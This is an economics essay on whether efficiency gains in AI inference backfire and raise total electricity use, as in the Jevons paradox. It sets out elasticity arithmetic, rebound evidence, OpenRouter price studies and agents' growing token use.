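In *The Coal Question* (1865), the English economist William Stanley Jevons warned that Britain would run out of cheap coal. He disagreed with the many people who expected better engines and furnaces to make the supply last longer, calling it "wholly a confusion of ideas" to suppose that using fuel economically meant using less of it.

Jevons started from the fact that an industry's coal use equals the number of works multiplied by the average amount each one burns. If a blast furnace needs less coal for each ton of iron, the trade becomes more profitable. The profits attract capital, the price of pig iron falls and customers buy more. Eventually the additional furnaces burn more coal than the improvement saved in the old ones. Even if that does not happen within the iron trade, cheaper iron stimulates other industries that burn coal.

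Jevons's main evidence was the steam engine, whose efficiency rose about tenfold between 1769 and 1859 while its use spread from pumping out mines to driving factories. Thomas Savery's early engine burned so much coal that hardly anyone could afford to run it, so it used practically no coal in total. Jevons expected the same pattern with the steam plough, which at the time could barely compete with horses. In Scottish ironmaking, the coal needed per ton of iron fell by more than two-thirds, and the industry's total coal use then rose tenfold, which implies that iron output grew more than thirtyfold.

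Jevons made an exception for household fires, which used about a third of British coal. He thought most of any saving there would last. A family that burns less coal has no product to sell more cheaply. According to *William Stanley Jevons and The Coal Question* (2001), John Maynard Keynes described Jevons's argument in 1936 as "over-strained and exaggerated".

### The modern version

The economists Daniel Khazzoom and Leonard Brookes revived the argument in the 1980s, when governments were promoting efficiency as a way to save energy. They argued that efficiency improvements might raise energy consumption instead. In *The Khazzoom-Brookes Postulate and Neoclassical Growth* (1992), Harry Saunders examined their claim using the standard theory of economic growth, in which output depends on labour, capital and other inputs such as energy. He found that backfire could occur under fairly reasonable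 conditions, but did not claim to have proved that it does.

The size of the rebound depends mostly on how easily firms can use energy in place of other inputs. *The Energy Rebound Battle*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts how Saunders tried several mathematical descriptions of production and found this each time. If firms cannot substitute, a more efficient machine does the same work with less energy, but if they can, cheaper energy services take over work that people or other equipment used to do. Substitution looks easy with AI, since a company can buy tokens instead of an employee's hours for at least some tasks.

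Saunders also found that efficiency gains in labour or capital can increase energy use. Cheaper chips, for example, do not reduce the electricity used per token, but they lower the price of inference, which increases use and therefore total electricity demand.

### Direct, indirect and economy-wide rebound

Direct rebound is extra use of the service that became more efficient. The UK Energy Research Centre's page *An assessment of the evidence for economy-wide energy savings* gives the example of a driver who buys a more fuel-efficient car and then drives further. In AI, direct rebound is the extra inference that customers buy because inference is cheaper.

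Indirect rebound is the extra energy used elsewhere in the economy because of an efficiency improvement. A family that insulates its loft may spend the savings on a flight abroad, which uses fuel. Steve Sorrell (2011), an energy economist at the University of Sussex, describes a similar chain among producers, in which a more efficient steel plant lowers the price of steel, which lowers the price of cars, which leads to more driving. He also counts embodied energy, the energy needed to make the efficient equipment. For AI, that would include the energy used to make chips and build data centres.

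Economy-wide rebound is the sum of direct and indirect rebound, including the energy used because the whole economy grows faster. Direct rebound can be small even when economy-wide rebound is large, so a percentage is hard to interpret unless the study reporting it states which effects are included.

### The condition for backfire

For direct rebound, the arithmetic starts from an identity like the one Jevons used:

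electricity = amount of service ÷ efficiency

Efficiency here means the amount of service provided per kilowatt-hour, such as the number of answers of a given quality. If efficiency rises tenfold, electricity use falls unless people use at least ten times as much of the service.

How much more they use depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in use when the price falls by 1 percent. Suppose that the price falls in the same proportion as the electricity per unit, which economists call full pass-through, and that the elasticity stays constant. If efficiency rises by a factor g, the price falls by a factor g and use rises by g to the power of the elasticity. Dividing by the higher efficiency gives:

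new electricity use ÷ old electricity use = g^(elasticity − 1)

Electricity use falls when the elasticity is below 1, because the exponent is then negative, and rises when the elasticity is above 1. The table applies the formula to a tenfold gain.

| Price elasticity | Use multiplied by | Electricity multiplied by | Rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 0.32 | 24% |
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 100% |
| 1.1 | 12.6 | 1.26 | 129% |
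| 1.5 | 32 | 3.2 | 340% |

The common textbook rule that direct rebound equals the price elasticity is accurate for small efficiency gains. If efficiency improves by 1 percent and the elasticity is 0.5, use grows by about 0.5 percent, which cancels half of the saving. For a tenfold gain at the same elasticity, the possible saving is 90 percent and the actual saving is 68 percent, so the rebound is only 24 percent. Rebound exceeds 100 percent, which is called backfire, when the elasticity is above 1, whatever the size of the gain.

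By the usual definition, any increase in use caused by a lower price is rebound, but only backfire, meaning rebound above 100 percent, requires a demand elasticity above 1. Writers on AI sometimes confuse the two. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (Wiesner, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025), for example, states that direct rebound requires elastic demand. The paper mainly argues that demand for reasoning models has no natural ceiling, because more computation keeps improving the answers. Wiesner and colleagues expect developers to reinvest even a 10-fold gain in hardware efficiency and a 1,000-fold gain in software efficiency. With those gains, electricity use would fall unless people used 10,000 times as much computation. That is possible over a long period, but it requires more than better answers. Customers must also value the improvement at more than it costs, and they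 may stop paying for extra accuracy on a routine email long before the model reaches its limit.

The formula's weakest assumption is that elasticity is constant. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (Hull and Sattath, 2026) uses a straight-line demand curve, along which demand becomes less elastic as the price falls. If the elasticity on that line is 1.1 at the starting price, a tenfold price cut only doubles use, and electricity falls by 80 percent. With a constant elasticity of 1.1, electricity would rise by 26 percent. On the straight line, backfire from a tenfold cut requires a starting elasticity above 10. An elasticity measured from a 10 or 20 percent price change is therefore a poor guide to the effect of a tenfold cut.

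Hull and Sattath developed their model for cryptocurrency, where the same condition applies. Bitcoin miners earn rewards by running calculations that have no other use. Some computer scientists propose that miners instead do matrix multiplication, the main arithmetic of AI, and sell the results. The rewards would then subsidise useful computation, lowering its price. In one example, the rewards equal a quarter of what customers spend on that computation, and the starting elasticity is 3. The price falls by a sixth, use rises by half, and total electricity consumption rises by 20 percent even though miners have stopped the useless calculations.

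Backfire does not necessarily make people worse off. In the same example, the users' gain is worth about 21 percent of what they originally spent. Each additional dollar of electricity would have to cause more than 83 cents of damage, such as pollution, to outweigh that gain.

### When price and energy fall by different amounts

Full pass-through poorly describes an efficiency gain that saves only electricity, because electricity is a small part of the cost of inference. If electricity is a tenth of the cost, which is probably too high for AI, a server that produces the same number of tokens with half the electricity lowers the provider's cost by 5 percent. With an elasticity of 1.1, a 5 percent price cut raises token use by 5.8 percent. Electricity use is then 0.5 × 1.058, or about 53 percent of its original level. The rebound is about 6 percent, even though the elasticity is above the threshold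 of 1.

For small gains of this kind, direct rebound equals the elasticity multiplied by electricity's share of the price. Rebound therefore exceeds 100 percent only if the elasticity is above 10 when electricity is a tenth of the price, or above 20 when it is a twentieth. An elasticity of 20 is larger than economists would expect for almost any product. Hull and Sattath find a similar effect of cost shares in their model. If electricity makes up 80 percent of the cost of mining but 40 percent of the cost of useful computation, and the rewards are small, total electricity use rises only if the elasticity is above 2.

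Most of the large efficiency gains in AI, however, have saved chip time as well as electricity, so full pass-through is a reasonable approximation for them and the threshold is close to 1.

Because cheaper chips and smaller margins also lower the price, the formula needs separate factors for price and energy:

new electricity use ÷ old electricity use = (fall in price)^elasticity ÷ (fall in electricity per unit)

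For a fixed level of performance, electricity per task falls 2.4- to 4-fold a year and the price falls 5- to 10-fold. If electricity per task falls threefold in a year, the price falls sevenfold and the elasticity is 0.7, then use rises 3.9-fold and total electricity use rises by 30 percent. The elasticity above which total electricity use rises is somewhere between 0.4 and 0.9, depending on where in these ranges the two falls lie.

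So falling prices can raise AI's electricity use even when demand is inelastic. Energy efficiency alone would not have caused this rise, so it is not strictly backfire. If the price had fallen only threefold, in line with the energy saving, use would have risen 2.2-fold and electricity consumption would have fallen by 28 percent. The rest of the increase in use comes from cheaper chips and thinner margins, the effect that Saunders described for inputs other than energy. The cause makes no difference to the load on the grid, but it matters for policy, because slower progress in energy efficiency would not prevent growth caused by cheaper chips.

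If a site cannot get more power from the grid and its operator uses any saved electricity to run more servers, the rebound is 100 percent. The elasticity of demand does not affect this until the operator runs out of customers willing to pay more than the cost of serving them.

### Growth that would have happened anyway

Rebound covers only the extra use that the efficiency gain causes. AI use also grows because models become able to do new things, people get into the habit of using them, companies build them into software and incomes rise. Total electricity use depends on all of these, so it can rise whatever the size of the rebound.

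Electricity use at AI-focused data centres rose by 50 percent in 2025. If efficiency tripled that year, the amount of computing service must have grown to 4.5 times its 2024 level. Assuming the price also fell by two-thirds, the table divides that growth between the lower price and everything else for three possible elasticities, with electricity use in 2024 set to 100.

| Price elasticity | Growth in use from the lower price | Growth from other causes | Electricity without the efficiency gain | Actual electricity | Effect of the gain |
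|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7-fold | 2.6-fold | 260 | 150 | 42% lower |
| 1 | 3-fold | 1.5-fold | 150 | 150 | none |
| 1.1 | 3.3-fold | 1.3-fold | 134 | 150 | 12% higher |

The actual figures are the same in every row. In the top row, efficiency saved a great deal of electricity, and use grew mainly for other reasons. In the bottom row, the efficiency gain increased electricity use. Only evidence about how customers respond to price can distinguish the two. The column for electricity without the gain is also realistic only if the industry could have obtained enough chips and power, which is doubtful for the top row. A shortage would probably have raised prices and held use down.

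Jevons's Scottish iron example has the same weakness. The writer he quoted on the iron trade credited the new smelting method with only "some part" of the trade's growth. Britain was building its railways in the same decades and would have bought more iron even at the old price. Coal use rose tenfold, but the figures do not show how much of the rise came from the more efficient furnaces.

Rising incomes explain little of the growth in AI use over a single year. Even with the high income elasticity of 2.5 in *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity*, income growth of 3 percent a year would raise use by only about 8 percent a year.

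Better models are harder to separate from efficiency because developers often use efficiency gains to build them. If a company reduces the electricity needed for each calculation and then releases a model that does more calculations per answer, the electricity per answer may stay the same. Counting answers would then show no efficiency gain and no rebound, while counting answers of fixed quality would show a large gain, followed by a large increase in the quality that people use. The second measure fits the economic definition better, but it requires judging how many old answers one new answer is worth and estimating which models the company would have released anyway. There is no standard method for doing either, so estimates of AI's rebound will differ even when researchers agree on the electricity figures.

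### What studies of other energy uses have found

Researchers have measured direct rebound most often for households. *Energy efficiency and consumption* (Greening, Greene and Difiglio, 2000), a survey of mainly American studies, reported direct rebound of 10 to 30 percent for home heating and driving, 5 to 12 percent for home lighting and 0 to 50 percent for air conditioning. In *The Rebound Effect* (2007), a report on a review of more than 500 studies for UKERC, Sorrell concluded that direct rebound for household energy services in rich countries was generally below 30 percent. He judged economy-wide rebound to be at least 10 percent and in some cases above 50 percent.

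Severin Borenstein (2015), in *A Microeconomic Framework for Evaluating Energy Efficiency Rebound and Some Implications*, divided rebound into two effects. In the substitution effect, people use more of the more efficient service because it has become cheaper relative to the alternatives. In the income effect, people spend the money they save on other things that also take energy to make or run. In his example calculations for cars and lighting, total rebound was roughly 10 to 40 percent.

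Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner (2016), in *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy*, found little support in existing research for the backfire hypothesis, except in the case of what they called the macroeconomic rebound effect. They considered that effect poorly understood, especially where efficiency leads to further innovation and productivity growth. They also distinguished efficiency gains that cost nothing from those that result from a particular policy. A free gain lowers the cost of the service by the full value of the energy saved. If a regulation instead requires a more expensive car or boiler, the higher purchase price leaves owners with less money to spend than a free gain would.

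In *Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects* (2021), Paul Brockway, Steve Sorrell and colleagues reviewed 33 studies and found that economy-wide rebound may cancel more than half of the expected energy savings. They argued that global energy scenarios allow too little for rebound and may therefore underestimate future demand. The IEA's High Efficiency case for data centres assumes no rebound, so it may also underestimate demand.

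These conclusions differ partly because the studies measured different things. Household studies can compare real people who face different fuel prices, and their results mostly agree, but they miss effects on economic growth. Studies of whole economies include those effects, usually by simulating an economy with and without an efficiency gain. Their results depend on how easily firms in the model can substitute energy for other inputs, the assumption that Saunders found to be decisive. There is strong evidence that direct household rebound is well below 100 percent. Weaker evidence suggests that economy-wide rebound is much larger, and it does not rule out backfire.

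Neither body of evidence applies easily to AI. Most people want their homes only so warm and have limited time to drive, so demand for heating and driving eventually levels off. AI may have no comparable limit, since software can use it without anyone reading the result. Hull and Sattath cite Galvin's 2015 argument that electronics can show a large rebound because cheaper computation leads to new applications. The household studies also mostly cover efficiency gains of a few tens of percent, while AI has had several-fold gains in a single year. In one respect, AI should show less rebound than driving, because electricity is only a small part of the cost of an additional token, while fuel is a large part of the cost of an additional kilometre.

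### AI's effect on the whole economy

If AI makes the economy grow faster, people will travel, build and manufacture more, and most of the resulting energy use will take place outside data centres. The IEA's April 2026 report estimates that this additional growth could raise world energy demand in 2035 by 0.9 to 2.6 percent, or 6 to 19 exajoules (EJ), according to Spencer and Singh's account of the relevant chapter. The report's summary gives 1 to 4 percent, but this is probably the rounded range for the rise in world economic output, which the chapter puts at 1.3 to 3.8 percent.

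An exajoule is about 278 TWh, so 6 to 19 EJ is roughly 1,700 to 5,300 TWh. This range covers all energy, including petrol, gas and coal as well as electricity. The IEA's scenarios for data centre electricity use in 2035 run from about 700 to 1,700 TWh, or 2.5 to 6 EJ. AI's effect on energy use through economic growth could therefore be several times the electricity that data centres use.

For this estimate, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) used experiments on how much AI speeds up particular tasks to calculate productivity gains for each industry and country, then traced how trade between them spread those gains. The IEA put the extra output into its energy models for each major economy. In these models, each additional 1 percent of output raises energy demand by about 0.7 percent. The ratio is below 1 because AI mainly benefits finance, software and professional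 services in high-income countries, where additional output needs comparatively little energy.

In advanced economies, current trends point to falling energy demand, and the AI boost would cancel that decline at the top of the IEA's range. In emerging and developing economies, the boost would raise growth in energy demand by 2035 from 13 percent to up to 16 percent, with most of the additional output in China and India.

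Both stages are uncertain. The growth forecast may already include some of AI's contribution, which would then be counted twice, and job losses could reduce household spending. Richer households might also replace old cars and boilers sooner, which would lower the estimate. The IEA separately estimates that wide use of existing AI tools could save about 14 EJ a year in factories, buildings and transport by 2035, if companies overcome barriers such as poor data and a lack of skills. It does not subtract this saving from the growth effect, because the two estimates differ too much in scope and reliability. The scenarios in its *World Energy Outlook* include neither estimate.

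The IEA's estimate measures the effect of AI, whereas economy-wide rebound is only the part due to more efficient inference. To estimate that part, researchers would have to compare the actual economy with one in which AI existed but had not become more efficient. No published study appears to have done this.

A rough calculation shows how large that part would need to be for backfire. Suppose inference uses about 300 TWh a year, near the middle of the range that the IEA's projection implies for 2030, and an efficiency gain halves that figure. The possible saving is 150 TWh, or 0.54 EJ. The low end of the growth effect is 6 EJ, so if the efficiency gain caused 9 percent of it, the additional energy use would cancel the whole saving, even if the lower price did not lead anyone to buy more tokens. Including the fuel energy that power stations lose as heat could double the saving and raise the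 required share to nearly a fifth.

Whether one efficiency gain could contribute that much again depends on how far it lowers the price. A gain that saves only electricity would lower the price too little to account for a tenth of AI's effect on the economy. A gain that also halves the number of chips needed could plausibly bring AI to many firms that could not otherwise afford it, and economy-wide backfire would then be possible even with a modest direct rebound.

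## How strongly AI use responds to price

Nobody has measured the price elasticity of demand for AI as a whole. Researchers have estimated how customers respond when one seller or model becomes cheaper than the others, with results from about 0.5 to 2. Most of these estimates include customers who switched sellers or models, which adds nothing to total use. An efficiency gain that lowers the price in proportion increases total electricity use only if the elasticity of the whole market is above 1.

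### Different prices for the same model

The most careful estimates come from Demirer and colleagues, who used 2025 data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where several companies often host the same open-weight model at different prices. Each of their 32,539 observations is the number of tokens one host processed with one model on one day. They estimated how this number changed with price, allowing for each host's speed, its delay before the first token and the longest input it accepted.

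| Comparison | Price elasticity | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All hosts and models on the same day | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| Hosts of the same model | 1.08 | 0.19 |
| Hosts of the same model on the same day, each relative to its usual level | 1.11 | 0.22 |

The 0.55 estimate is too low because better models cost more and also attract more use, which hides part of the effect of price. Comparing hosts of the same model removes this distortion and doubles the estimate. Also accounting for lasting differences between hosts, such as reputation, barely changes the doubled estimate.

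Demirer and colleagues see limited scope for the Jevons paradox in the short run, although they estimate a price elasticity of 1.11. That figure describes what happens when one host cuts its price, and some of the tokens the host gains come from customers who already used the same model elsewhere. Suppose a 10 percent cut brings a host 11 percent more tokens, and half of the extra tokens come from rival hosts. If every host made the same cut, use would rise by only about 5.5 percent, an elasticity of 0.55. The half is an illustration, since the study does not measure it. But any switching makes the market's elasticity smaller than the host's, and a small amount could bring it below 1.

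The estimate is also imprecise. Its standard error implies a 95 percent interval of about 0.7 to 1.5. Some of the measured response may come from OpenRouter's software, which favours cheaper hosts when customers let it choose. Conversely, a host that is short of chips may raise its price when demand is strongest, which would make customers look less sensitive to price than they are.

Demirer and colleagues estimated the elasticities from OpenRouter data alone. They also had data from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, but used it for other questions, such as how many models a firm uses at once.

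### New models and new uses

Model launches give some idea of how much use is new rather than switched from other models. Demirer and colleagues tracked use of the most popular models on OpenRouter for 20 days before and after several launches. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as many tokens as use of the new model rose, and use of other companies' models hardly changed. Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and cheap model, the same month. It displaced little use of rival models, and total use on the platform grew along with use of Gemini 2.0 Flash.

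This pattern suggests that a better model mostly replaces its predecessor, while a cheap one can bring in work that nobody was paying for before. The evidence is thin, though, because total tokens stayed close to their trend after every major launch except one, that of xAI's cheap coding model, Grok Code Fast 1. A large new customer arriving in the same weeks would produce the same pattern.

*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens processed through OpenRouter, finds that demand is inelastic overall but that price sensitivity varies by customer. Companies with critical tasks pay high prices for models they trust, while hobbyists and automated development work move to cheap ones. The study finds some evidence of a Jevons paradox among very cheap, fast models, which people used for far more tasks. Yet many open models with prices near zero attracted little use because they were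 unreliable or suited no particular job. A low price therefore seems to increase use only once a model is good enough for the work.

Customers also pay widely different prices. In late 2025, according to Demirer and colleagues, OpenRouter customers paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for search engine optimisation and $0.17 for translation. A single elasticity for the whole market would average over groups that probably respond very differently to price changes.

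### A Jevons paradox claimed and withdrawn

In January 2026, Zhang and Zhang claimed in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* to have found a "structural Jevons paradox". They argued that when tokens become cheaper, developers run the same software more often and also redesign it to reason for longer, read more context and call more tools, so each request uses more tokens. In their model, this makes demand for computing strongly elastic.

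One estimate comes from a simulated economy, in which halving the price of tokens gave an elasticity of 1.42. The simulated developers increased their software's reasoning depth by 45 percent, its memory by 38 percent and its use of tools by 25 percent. The simulation contained only the mechanisms that its underlying theory assumed, so it could show what those assumptions imply but not whether real developers behave that way.

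Even the figure of 1.42 needs care, because with a price change this large, its implications depend on how the percentages are measured. If both are measured from their starting values, halving the price would raise use by 71 percent, and spending would fall. If each change is instead measured from the midpoint between the old and new values, use would grow 2.8-fold and spending would rise, as Zhang and Zhang report.

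By December 2026, Zhang and Zhang had rewritten the paper around real data and retitled it *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*. Its conclusion is about how quickly a model loses its market value and does not claim a Jevons paradox. The theory still implies that developers build more complex software when tokens are cheap, but Zhang and Zhang could not determine from the data whether a lower price raises or lowers the number of tokens per request.

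The new version estimates how a model's share of use on OpenRouter responds to its price, from 11,004 weekly observations between February 2024 and May 2026. The methods give different answers:

| Method | Price coefficient |
|---|---|
| Comparing models of similar capability, speed and type | 0.69 |
| Tracking a model's share after its developer changed the list price | 0.87 |
| Allowing a developer's own models to compete more closely with each other | 0.94 |
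| Inferring customers' sensitivity from developers' profit margins | 1.39 to 1.87 |
| Inferring it from how prices rise with capability | 1.62 to 2.05 |

The coefficient is approximately the price elasticity for a model with a small market share. The estimates based on margins are higher because they assume that developers set the most profitable price. This rules out an elasticity below 1, at which a developer could earn more by raising its price. The assumption may not hold for some developers, since companies competing for customers often accept lower profits for a time.

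Zhang and Zhang also looked for a sudden price change that could serve as an experiment, and examined the release of DeepSeek's cheap R1 model in January 2025. But rival developers barely changed their list prices, and the same calculation gave similar results in any other eight-week period. Zhang and Zhang concluded that the episode provides little evidence of how customers respond to price.

All of these figures describe competition for market share. If every developer cut its prices by the same proportion, shares would stay roughly the same, and the coefficients would not predict how much total use would grow.

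### The GPT-5.6 discounts

In the summer of 2026, the prices of two OpenAI models on OpenRouter fell much more sharply, by more than half within days. OpenAI had released the GPT-5.6 family on 9 July, with Luna as the cheapest model, Terra in the middle and Sol at the top. From 27 July to 14 August, OpenRouter customers could buy Terra and Luna at half price. On 30 July, OpenAI also cut its own list prices by 80 percent for Luna and 20 percent for Terra. Together, the two reductions made Luna 90 percent cheaper and Terra 60 percent cheaper on OpenRouter.

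The episode resembles an experiment because the price changed suddenly, for reasons such as efficiency gains and competition that had little to do with demand for these models that week. Sol, which came out the same day and stayed at its list price, provides a comparison.

OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports daily use before and during the discounts. The last two columns of the table are calculated from its figures.

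| Model | Price from 30 July, compared with before | Daily tokens | Spending | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | 10% | 13.8-fold | 1.4-fold | 1.1 |
| Terra | 40% | 5.6-fold | 2.2-fold | 1.9 |
| Sol | 100% | 1.1-fold | 1.1-fold | – |

Token use grew by more than prices fell, so customers spent more on both Luna and Terra. The calculation uses the lowest price for the whole period, although the discount was only 50 percent for the first three days. Correcting for this raises Luna's elasticity to about 1.3 and Terra's to almost 2.

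These elasticities are for single models, and customers can easily switch to a discounted model from another. Terra and Luna together went from 0.7 to 7.8 percent of all tokens on OpenRouter. OpenRouter calculates that about three quarters of this gain in share came from other companies' models and the rest from OpenAI's other models. These figures don't show how many tokens were new, because every other model's share would have fallen even if Terra and Luna had brought in only new work.

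OpenRouter's other figures imply that total token use on the platform rose by roughly 6 to 15 percent. The upper limit follows from OpenAI's token volume, which nearly doubled while its share of the total rose 1.75-fold, from 7.1 to 12.4 percent. The lower limit follows from other companies' models, which processed slightly more tokens than before despite their smaller share.

The extra Terra and Luna tokens amounted to about 8 percent of earlier total use. If use would otherwise have stayed flat, the discounts could explain most or all of the growth. But a platform whose use grows fivefold a year would grow by about 9 percent in 19 days without any discount. On that assumption, most of the extra tokens replaced growth in the use of other models. The published figures are not enough to tell which case is correct.

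Use after the discounts ended is harder to explain by price. On 15 August the prices of Terra and Luna doubled to OpenAI's new list prices, but daily use of the two models then averaged 1.38 times its level during the discounts. About 32 percent of the more than 100,000 customers who had used the models kept using them, and 18 percent used them at least as heavily as before. In a post on X, OpenRouter attributed the higher volume mostly to "a few whales", meaning very large customers.

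The discounts may have persuaded those customers to build the models into their products, after which the price mattered less. If so, a temporary price cut can have a lasting effect that an elasticity does not capture. But OpenRouter had only six days of data after the discounts ended, and a few large customers could have arrived for unrelated reasons. The models had also been on sale for only 18 days when the discounts began, so use may still have been growing.

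Sol got its own half-price discount on 17 August, and its use jumped immediately. This makes it less likely that something specific to Terra and Luna caused the earlier jump, but it doesn't show whether the additional tokens were new to the market.

Token use can also rise without electricity use rising. Luna probably uses much less energy per token than the larger models it replaced. If a customer moved a job from a large model to Luna and then ran it twice as often, token use would double, but electricity use might fall.

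### Older estimates from cloud computing

Economists have studied how customers respond to price for longer in cloud computing, where companies rent servers by the hour. Hull and Sattath collected three estimates of the price elasticity of demand. Jiang, Lee and Zomaya found an elasticity of 1.2 for Amazon's cloud service in 2013, when it was still young. A more recent study found averages between 0.63 and 0.94 for different groups of rented machines, with only one category of large customers slightly above 1. Brand and colleagues found about 0.5 in a market where customers choose between standard machines and cheaper spare capacity.

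The estimates are consistent with demand being elastic while a technology is new and companies are still finding uses for it, then becoming less elastic as the technology matures. AI inference in 2026 is more like cloud computing in 2013 than cloud computing today. But the three studies used different data and methods, so the technology's age may not explain the difference between their estimates.

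| What became cheaper | Source | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| One host of an open-weight model | Demirer and colleagues | 1.1 |
| One model among many | Zhang and Zhang | 0.7 to 2 |
| Luna and Terra on OpenRouter | calculated from OpenRouter | 1.1 and 1.9 |
| Amazon's cloud service, 2013 | Jiang, Lee and Zomaya | 1.2 |
| Groups of rented cloud machines | recent study cited by Hull and Sattath | 0.63 to 0.94 |
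| Standard and spare cloud machines | Brand and colleagues | 0.5 |
| All AI inference at once | none | unknown |

### What these estimates miss

Customers take time to respond to a price change. A company has to test a model, change its software and decide which tasks to hand over, so it may not react right away. Zhang and Zhang estimate that only about 12 percent of the adjustment to a new price or model happens each week. At that pace, customers would take between five and six weeks to make half of the full response, and would make only about a third of it during a 19-day discount. Demirer and colleagues accept that year-on-year price falls might lead to far more use even if daily price changes do not. Their estimates therefore set no upper limit on the long-run elasticity.

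Over longer periods it becomes harder to separate the effect of price from that of better models. A comparison of 2024 with 2026 would show lower prices for a given level of performance and far more use, but it would also include two years of improvement in what models can do. Zhang and Zhang find that the best models improve by about one standard deviation a year on their capability scale, and that a lead of this size multiplies a model's share about fifteenfold. To gain as much from price alone, a model would have to become about 50 times cheaper with a price coefficient of 0.69, and about four times cheaper even with a coefficient of 2. Crediting all the growth in use to lower prices would therefore greatly overstate the elasticity.

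Because of these two problems, short-run studies probably understate how much price affects AI use in the long run, while simple comparisons over several years overstate it.

Nearly all the direct evidence also comes from a small and unusual part of the market. OpenRouter processed a little over 100 trillion tokens in 2025, about as many as Azure's AI service processed in the second quarter alone. Estimates of worldwide use range from 10 trillion to 100 trillion tokens a day, so OpenRouter carried around 1 percent of the total, with a range of 0.3 to 3 percent.

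OpenRouter customers can switch models easily, and Zhang and Zhang describe them as the part of the market most sensitive to price and capability. Large companies with long contracts probably respond less. People who use a free chatbot or a fixed monthly subscription don't pay per token, so cheaper inference affects their use only if the provider raises usage limits or offers a better model.

### Spending as evidence

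If the price of something falls and customers spend more on it, use must have grown by a larger factor than the price fell. Spending data cover much more of the market than OpenRouter's data do. Demirer and colleagues cite an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that companies' spending on access to AI models through programming interfaces rose from $3.5 billion at the start of 2025 to $8.4 billion by the middle of the year.

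Anthropic's revenue has grown even faster, from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (November 2026). That is a 12-fold rise in a year when the price of a fixed level of AI performance probably fell 5- to 10-fold.

Higher spending shows that demand is elastic only if falling prices alone caused it. The table shows how much of the 12-fold rise other causes would have to explain at different elasticities, assuming a sevenfold price fall, which is near the middle of that range.

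| Price elasticity | Effect of the lower price on spending | Growth left for other causes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | falls by 62% | 32-fold |
| 1 | none | 12-fold |
| 1.1 | rises by 21% | 10-fold |
| 1.5 | rises 2.6-fold | 4.6-fold |
| 2.3 | rises 12-fold | none |

Price alone could explain the whole rise only if the elasticity were about 2.3, which is above every direct estimate. The direct estimates include switching, so the market-wide elasticity should be lower than most of them. Most of Anthropic's growth must therefore have come from other causes, including better models, new products and customers who left its competitors.

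Anthropic's revenue grew by about 144 percent in the second quarter of 2026 and by about 47 percent in the third. Growth should not have slowed so abruptly if a steady fall in prices were driving it.

One company's revenue is a poor measure of the total market, because some of its customers may have come from rivals. The Menlo Ventures figures avoid this problem but lead to a similar conclusion. At the same rate of price decline, elasticity would have to be about 1.9 to explain a 2.4-fold rise in six months. Spending data therefore show that demand for AI has grown very quickly, but not that falling prices were the main reason.

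a16z's *Jevons or Bust*, an article from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, reaches a similar impasse with OpenRouter's data. The price per million tokens fell to about a third of its earlier level while paid use rose. On whether the lower price caused the increase, its answer is "seems like it, but it's a little hard to tell".

### Who believes that backfire is under way

Litowitz and colleagues make the strongest claim, that the Jevons paradox "applies directly to the token economy" and that DeepSeek's cheap model led to an explosion of demand rather than lower energy use. DeepSeek won many customers, and open-weight models rose from about 25 percent of OpenRouter's tokens in January 2025 to 45 percent in August. But by December their share was back to 25 percent, because customers had moved to new closed models such as Grok Code Fast 1. Switching between models produces changes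 in share like these, which do not show how much use would have grown if DeepSeek had charged as much as its rivals.

*The Headless Firm* (2026) argues that computing for important decisions will remain expensive because demand for deeper reasoning grows as the cost per token falls. Zhang and Zhang's January paper describes the same mechanism, but nobody has shown that falling prices make requests longer. Developers might use longer reasoning at any price because it gives better answers.

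*Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) more cautiously describes large price cuts alongside growing use as "consistent with a Jevons-like rebound" and adds that cheaper tokens can raise long-run use when demand is elastic. The same facts are also consistent with inelastic demand that grows for other reasons, so they cannot show whether demand is elastic. OpenRouter put the Jevons paradox in the title of its post on the discounts, but the company earns a fee on each sale, so it benefits if people believe that cheaper tokens increase spending.

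By contrast, Demirer and colleagues doubt that backfire happens in the short run, and *State of AI* finds that demand is inelastic overall. Both studies rely mainly on data from OpenRouter's customers, who should be unusually sensitive to price. If demand is only weakly elastic or inelastic among them, it is probably even less elastic among large companies. Neither study measures long-run demand, so their findings don't rule out backfire in the long run.

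A short-run elasticity of 0.5 to 1 for the whole market fits this evidence best, though this is a judgement, not a measurement. Long-run elasticity is probably higher, possibly above 1, because cheaper tokens make new kinds of software worth building.

Much of the disagreement matters less for total electricity use than it seems to, because total use can rise even if the elasticity is below 1. Cheaper chips and thinner margins lower the price along with efficiency gains, so the threshold above which total use can rise is somewhere between 0.4 and 0.9. If the elasticity is between that threshold and 1, efficiency gains alone would not increase electricity use, as the economists who doubt backfire argue, but total use would still rise, as people who expect cheaper AI to use more electricity predict.

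## How agents change the amount of inference per task

Customers also buy more tokens because they give more of their work to agents, which make many model calls to complete a job instead of giving one answer. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* reports that OpenRouter's weekly volume rose from 0.4 trillion tokens in December 2024 to 27 trillion in March 2026. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) reports that it had reached 164 trillion by October 2026. Agents now dominate the platform's largest applications, so electricity use can grow much faster than the number of requests.

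### One task, step by step

*Electricity use of AI coding agents* (Couch, 2026) describes how one typed message in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can set off 5 or 10 long model calls. Before the programmer types anything, the context (all the text the model receives with a call) already holds almost 20,000 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions. When the programmer asks for a bug fix, the model responds by requesting a tool, such as a file search. The programmer's computer runs the search and automatically sends back the result, together with the instructions, the original request and everything exchanged so far. This repeats until the model returns an answer instead of another tool request.

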